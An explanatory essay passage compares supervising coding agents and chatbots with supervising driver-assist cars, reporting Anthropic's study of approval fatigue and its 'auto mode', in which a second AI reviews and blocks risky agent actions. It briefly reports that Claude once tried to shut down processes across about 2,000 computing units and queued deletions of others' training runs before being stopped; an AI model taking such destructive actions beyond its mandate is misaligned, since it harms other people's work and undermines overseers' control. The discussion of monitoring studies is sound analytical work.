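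*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of how often people miss dangerous actions when supervising a coding agent. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, and at some point in each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

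That decline looks much like complacency at the wheel. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue". There are reasons to doubt the exact figures. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not destroy anything they cared about. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. The company was also using the study to justify a product change.

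In its records of real use, users approved 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove they were inattentive, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. People may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of vigilance. Still, they suggest that users pay more attention to requests that need their judgement than to repetitive ones.

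Many users had also reduced the number of approval requests they saw. About 62% had at some time turned the checks off or told the program to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some Autopilot drivers similarly hung weights on the steering wheel to avoid reminders to hold it, although Tesla meant to prevent this, while Anthropic provided the settings that reduced requests.

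Anthropic responded by relying less on the supervisor. On 14 August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI system reviews each action and blocks the ones it considers risky. In the study, this system blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The human testers refused only six of those it let through, so adding their check would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%. The testers had little to lose, however, so the result may not hold for users with more at stake.

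Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may come partly from who they were or what they were doing. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Carmakers have mostly dealt with inattentive drivers by adding reminders and cameras, and IIHS's surveys suggest that drivers accept these. To copy Anthropic's approach, a carmaker would need a second system that catches dangerous errors before it could remove the reminders.

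### Where the comparison with driving fails

The most obvious difference is that a driver may have only a second or two to correct the car, while a chatbot's user can leave an answer overnight before checking it. The extra time makes chatbots much easier to supervise for a motivated user, but it is of little use to someone who has no particular reason to think an answer is wrong. The testers could have taken as long as they liked over the dangerous command, and most of them approved it anyway. The Australian workers who didn't evaluate AI output had no need to react within seconds either.

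Users can also undo most chatbot errors. They can correct a wrong date, and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code. The exceptions are usually errors that have effects outside the conversation. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that a voter given the wrong year's rules may miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have ended other people's training runs, before auto mode stopped it. People who tolerate a chatbot's mistakes in a shopping list may not tolerate mistakes like these.

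Price also matters. An FSD subscriber pays $99 a month, or $1,188 a year, while many people use chatbots for free and can stop at any time. Their continued use shows that they find chatbots worth their time, which is a lower bar than finding them worth that much money.

The comparison with self-driving cars is weakest when a chatbot's error harms someone other than its user. A supervised car endangers its driver and other people, so the driver has a strong reason to pay attention. A lawyer who cites a case invented by a chatbot risks a fine, but the client may lose the lawsuit, and the other side must pay its lawyers to search for a precedent that doesn't exist. In the Australian survey, 51% of workers had presented AI-generated content as their own. Their colleagues and customers could not know that it needed checking and had no say in the decision to rely on it. Surveys of trust among chatbot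 users do not include these people.
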